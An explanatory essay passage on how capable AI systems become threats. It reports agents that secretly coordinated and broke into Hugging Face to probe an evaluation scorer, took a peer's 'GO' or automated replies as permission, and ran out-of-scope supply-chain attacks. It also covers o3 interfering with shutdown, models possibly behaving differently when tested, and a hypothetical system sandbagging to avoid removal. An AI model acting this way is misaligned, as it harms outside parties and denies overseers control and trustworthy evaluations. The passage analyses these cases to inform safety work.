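Chance is perhaps the hardest explanation to rule out. Training the same model twice with different seeds can give somewhat different results, and Rivera and Africa trained each version only once. Tice and colleagues did the same, because each run took about 20,000 hours on specialised chips. Hao and Ho also used a single seed, but the effect went in the expected direction in 72 of 75 comparisons across five models, which is unlikely to be luck. Ishikawa and colleagues guarded best against chance, using five seeds for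 each version, but they didn't test whether a model would resist shutdown or seek power.

What models say about themselves is also weak evidence of what they would do. *Strangers to Themselves*, a 2026 paper, found across nine evaluations that models' accounts of their own behaviour mostly describe AI assistants in general. Asking in the first person made the answers more flattering but no more specific to the model. Many of Chua and colleagues' results rely on what models say, as do those of Hao and Ho, whose models chose from lists of options and never acted on a real server.

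Changing a model's behaviour can also change how it describes itself. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) reports that models' views of themselves changed again after training had corrected their bad behaviour. In the experiments on AGI and consciousness, researchers know that the change in self-description came first because they made it themselves, but they don't know the order for Claude Opus 4.0 and 4.1. Without any special training, both models expressed uncertainty about whether they were conscious and had preferences much like those of the altered GPT-4.1. The uncertainty could have led to the preferences, the preferences could have led to the uncertainty, or the rest of their training could have produced both.

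### Would modesty last?

None of these experiments shows what happens to a modest self-concept as a system gets smarter. Ishikawa and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen3, but they compared scores on standard tests, which don't measure ambition. GPT-4.1 reacted more strongly than the open models, but this doesn't settle the question either, because Rivera and Africa trained the open models with a lighter method that changes only a small set of added weights and may have missed part of the effect. Researchers could instead give the same training in modesty to a series of increasingly capable models and see whether the effect grows or fades.

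No one in these studies has taught a model to be modest and then put it through months of reinforcement learning on long jobs. Tice and colleagues left reinforcement learning out of their assistant training, and Hao and Ho didn't test whether the identities they gave their models would survive further training of any sort. Ishikawa and colleagues did use reinforcement learning, but only to change how the models talked about themselves. Long jobs would discourage modesty in a way that quizzes don't, because a model earns no reward if it turns down a task it could have done on the grounds that it is only a limited program. Training would then favour versions that either thought better of themselves or stopped letting their opinion of themselves keep them from attempting tasks.

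The experiments also never showed the models evidence against what they had learned to say. A model that claims to run on a toaster can keep claiming it indefinitely if people only ask about its feelings. Rivera and Africa could take the GPT-4.1 model that denied being AGI, show it a record of everything it had done better than the people in the office, and run the blackmail scenario again.

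## What makes a capable system a threat

If somebody reran the blackmail scenario and the model behaved perfectly even after reading about its achievements, that would be reassuring about its dispositions, or how it tends to act in a given situation. But whether it is a threat also depends on what it can do, what it has access to and what its users want.

A system can do damage only if it has both the capability and the access to do it. Given both, either its own dispositions or its users' intentions can make it dangerous, just as a car can be dangerous because its driver is reckless or, even with a careful driver, because its accelerator sticks.

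### Capable and harmless

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. In December 2026 it announced that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into the network's research systems in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours and cost $168.

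Nobody was harmed, because the network was fictional and internet access was off. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards, and no security team was defending the network. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, an official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. AISI, quoted by Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, points out that a real attacker would have to get past the models' safeguards, find a way into the network and outpace the defenders.

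Capability alone doesn't make a system a threat. It also needs access to things it could affect, and the inert brick is the extreme case of a system without any. But people can easily give a system too much access by mistake. In Zero Energy, a misconfigured router let both models reach internal systems from the start, which AISI hadn't intended. People also widen access on purpose, because a system that can't act on anything isn't much use to them.

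### Somebody else's goal

A system that only answers questions and has no ambitions of its own could still be a threat, because it would help anybody. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that people worry too much about whether a superintelligence would escape human control, and that the basic danger is the power it confers, whoever uses it. His main example is a member of a doomsday cult who asks a superintelligence to help make and release a virus as contagious as measles and as deadly as Ebola.

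A system that only answers questions would help a cultist as readily as an engineer working on a bridge. To refuse, it would have to care what happens after it answers or follow a rule about which questions not to answer, and its description includes neither.

Its owners could put a filter in front of it. Nielsen expects such arrangements to be unstable, because armies, open-source groups and people who value truth above everything will all draw the line in different places. Removing safeguards can also be cheap. He cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an open model far more helpful with pandemic agents. Even a good filter struggles if enough people try to get past it. If it stops 99% of catastrophic requests and 100 people make one each, the chance that at least one gets through is

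$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$$

assuming that its mistakes are independent.

A few people want to bring about the apocalypse. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some of them with scientific training, and its leaders made several attacks with sarin and other weapons. The attacks killed dozens of people but had less effect than the cult wanted. Nielsen worries that a superintelligence would give such groups the competence they have mostly lacked.

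Nielsen's argument depends on whether there is a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and easy technology that could end humanity. The claim that one exists is Bostrom's Vulnerable World hypothesis, and nobody knows if it is true. Nielsen thinks the best reply to his argument is that societies meet smaller problems first and adapt, as they did when the ozone layer thinned. He expects this to work for a while, then to fail if new capabilities arrive faster than institutions can adjust.

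A brick that only answers questions is a milder case than the superintelligence he has in mind, which can act in the physical world. A cultist with the brick's advice still needs a laboratory, materials and helpers who keep quiet, and the police could discover any of these. The brick would also answer the police's questions, but even a perfect understanding of a virus doesn't protect people until they are vaccinated. If one group can make such a brick, others probably can too, so no single owner would decide who may ask it questions.

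Nielsen also concludes that much work on alignment, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, may increase the danger. Well-behaved systems sell better, and the sales pay for more powerful ones. In a postscript, he compares alignment to arm strength for a swimmer who wants to reach the Olympics. She probably needs stronger arms, but she will eventually get slower if she trains nothing else. Nielsen is right that control isn't all of safety, but it is still necessary, because a system can do damage that none of its users wants.

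### Damage that doesn't count

The self-preserving brick might persuade the council to move a drain away from its wall. If the water then floods the neighbours' cellars, the brick's score doesn't change, because its criterion doesn't include cellars.

*If Anyone Builds It* argues that superintelligence would be dangerous because of this kind of indifference, even without malice. It imagines a system with thousands or millions of strange preferences, none of which is best satisfied by people being happy, alive and free. But it also predicts that such a system would prefer a universe it didn't have to share, which requires preferences that more resources would always help to satisfy. A system could do smaller harm, such as flooding a cellar, without preferences of that kind. The amount of damage depends on how much the system does and how many things its criterion leaves out, so a system with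 a modest goal can still do a lot of harm to the people around it.

Much simpler programs already cause harm in this way. Nielsen mentions the Flash Crash of 2010, when markets lost more than a trillion dollars in 36 minutes. Trading algorithms contributed to the crash. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a smaller case. On 4 July 2026, the company's AI agents overloaded an internal service they used to install software, and it went down. OpenAI doesn't report that any agent was trying to cause the outage.

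In both cases the damage was a by-product, and the programs would have done just as well without it. An agent can also cause harm as a step in its plan, even when its task is tiny. Later that month, agents using the same service broke into another company.

### A small task and a large break-in

OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. Each agent had to attack a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a short piece of data as proof. OpenAI intended the agents to work alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, describes how about 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. According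 to OpenAI, the agents ran code on dozens of the platform's servers and obtained some private data. Roughly 95% of the attackers were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to complete in the intended way. Most already had the correct flag, which they had worked out through a forbidden shortcut. But they believed an automated scorer would check their method, and they hoped Hugging Face held clues about how the scorer worked. METR concluded that they seemed to want mainly to understand the scorer rather than to steal answers.

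METR examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and found that 97 expressed an interest in the scorer and 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts. The scorer seemed to be the main motive for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%, but METR used AI to classify the motives and didn't have time to check the classifications carefully. OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions, though under either explanation the agents broke into a company to pass a test.

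The break-in didn't help the agents pass. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how an agent had found its flag, so agents that had a flag could have submitted it days earlier.

The instruction "find this flag" doesn't refer to Hugging Face, so these agents acquired their ambition while working on the task. An impossible task resembles the brick's pursuit of the last fraction of a percent, because there is always something else to try.

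Some of the agents' conduct went beyond their own tasks, which complicates the case. Two-thirds of the 100 were interested in shared infrastructure or credentials more generally. Some agents ruined their own chance of passing in order to run experiments for the others. OpenAI reports that they sometimes called themselves a "swarm" or a "collective", and believes that the unauthorised communication came from training in which agents learned to work in teams. An agent that wanted only to pass wouldn't have sacrificed its own chance. These agents seem to have wanted the group to pass as well, or to have had a habit of helping that nobody had taught them to limit.

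AISI later tested for similar behaviour in simulations. It counted how often OpenAI's models completed a supply-chain attack on targets outside the scope of their test. Such an attack involves tampering with software that other people will install. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the rates as 29.2% of runs for GPT-6 Astra, 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. The safeguards that normally block such attacks were off.

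Completing an attack takes skill as well as willingness, so these figures don't show that newer models are more willing to overstep by the same margin. A weaker model might try as often and fail. But the result shows how greater capability can make a bad habit a bigger problem, even if the habit stays the same.

### Narrow aims, misunderstood limits or a bad lock?

One reading of the July breach is that the agents had a narrow aim and would use almost any means to reach it. A reader of Planned Obsolescence, a blog where one of METR's investigators wrote about the case, suggested that the system was simply trying very hard to complete the task. The best evidence for this reading is that 93% of the tasks agents discussed on their message board came from the 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks that OpenAI's models had never solved. If the agents had wanted access to other companies for its own sake,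 those with solvable tasks should have been just as interested in it.

Training probably contributed. OpenAI found that attempts to cheat by probing the surrounding systems became more common during a training run that fed into the research model, and that the training then reinforced them.

The agents probably understood that the attack wasn't allowed. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the models may not have thought of their behaviour as cheating, but METR later found that agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. It found none that had concluded the attack was permitted. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope and then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of 533 agents that were on the message board before the attack began, over 90% joined in. A few refused. Hardly any considered telling a human, and none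 did.

Misunderstanding may explain more of an agent's behaviour in other cases. During AISI's tests in late July, agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet 19 times in 122 attempts, sometimes against real people. In its technical paper, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, AISI says it is uncertain how far the model recognised that the people were real.

A system can also know a limit but misjudge who may lift it. In the July breach, one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO", which it treated as authorisation. In AISI's September simulation, GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission and got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted that the reply was probably automated. AISI then rewrote the instructions to limit the scope to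 the listed parts of the environment, but the model still occasionally carried out a complete attack. Clearer wording had stopped o3 from interfering with its shutdown, but it did not always prevent attacks in this simulation.

Others blame the containment. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. OpenAI says one of its teams noticed an agent using a message board in late May. It also says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems, but no such monitoring was running on these tests.

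Better containment would very likely have prevented the breach, but weak containment doesn't explain why hundreds of agents tried to get out. OpenAI found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100 when it retested them with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT customers get. Instructions don't block access to anything, so at least part of that reduction may have come from changing what the models tried to do.

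The first reading best explains why the agents attacked, and poor containment explains why they succeeded. Misunderstanding seems to have played a smaller part. METR's account is limited because its investigators had six days on site and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read the records. They found no sign that it had lied to them, but they weren't confident they would have noticed.

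According to SecurityBrief UK, AISI is reviewing its tests so that containment doesn't depend on a model choosing not to test its limits, a precaution that makes sense whichever of these readings is correct.

### Why safety frameworks go by capability

Large AI developers have safety frameworks that say which precautions a model needs once it reaches certain thresholds, mostly of capability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that GPT-6 Astra reached "Critical", the company's highest level for cybersecurity, because with the right tools and access it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. This description doesn't mention what the model is trying to achieve or who will use it.

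One advantage is that precautions can come before any harm. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August, nearly four weeks before Astra's release, that the company could not rule out capabilities at this level.

Capability is also easier to demonstrate than good character. A model that breaks into a test network has shown that it can, while a model that behaves well has shown rather less. Suppose a model oversteps its limits once in every 1,000 jobs on average. The chance that 3,000 tests reveal nothing is

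$$0.999^{3000} \approx 0.05$$

so testers would need about 3,000 clean results to be 95% confident that the rate was no higher than that. If customers then gave the model a million jobs a day, it could still overstep 1,000 times a day. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. AISI named this as the main weakness of its September results, since GPT-6 Astra may have noticed signs of a simulation and acted differently. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) likewise warns that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability.

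A model's access and users can change after release, for example when a company connects the model to its payment system or a criminal steals a password. A capability threshold allows for this by assuming that the other conditions might turn out badly. OpenAI says its safeguards for models like Astra must deal with both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model itself. Crossing a single threshold therefore triggers safeguards against both people like Nielsen's cultist and a repeat of what happened in July.

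But harm can happen below the Critical threshold. The models that broke into Hugging Face had not reached it, since Astra was the first OpenAI model to do so. They were also running in an internal test, without many of the safeguards OpenAI applied to its public products. OpenAI now monitors the written reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever the model uses tools in an evaluation or in reinforcement learning. This is still a capability threshold, but it determines when the company starts to watch a model's conduct.

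Measuring capability is dangerous too, because testers have to give the model tools and often switch off its safeguards. The Hugging Face breach and AISI's July incident both began in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's Claude models also broke into three organisations' systems during such tests, after a misconfiguration left a test environment connected to the internet.

A capability test would also misjudge some of the bricks. The inert brick would score zero because it has no outputs, which is a fair measure of the danger but not of its understanding. The mistaken brick would also score zero, because it believes it can't do anything and so doesn't try. That score would greatly understate what it could do once somebody told it about its network connection.

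The answering brick might not reach OpenAI's Critical level because a person has to carry out each step, even if that person could do enormous damage with its advice. AISI's December test doesn't cover this danger, because it didn't measure how much the models could help a human attacker. The self-preserving brick could do well on the test, but it would have a reason to do badly on purpose if a high score might lead its owners to remove it from the wall and break it up.
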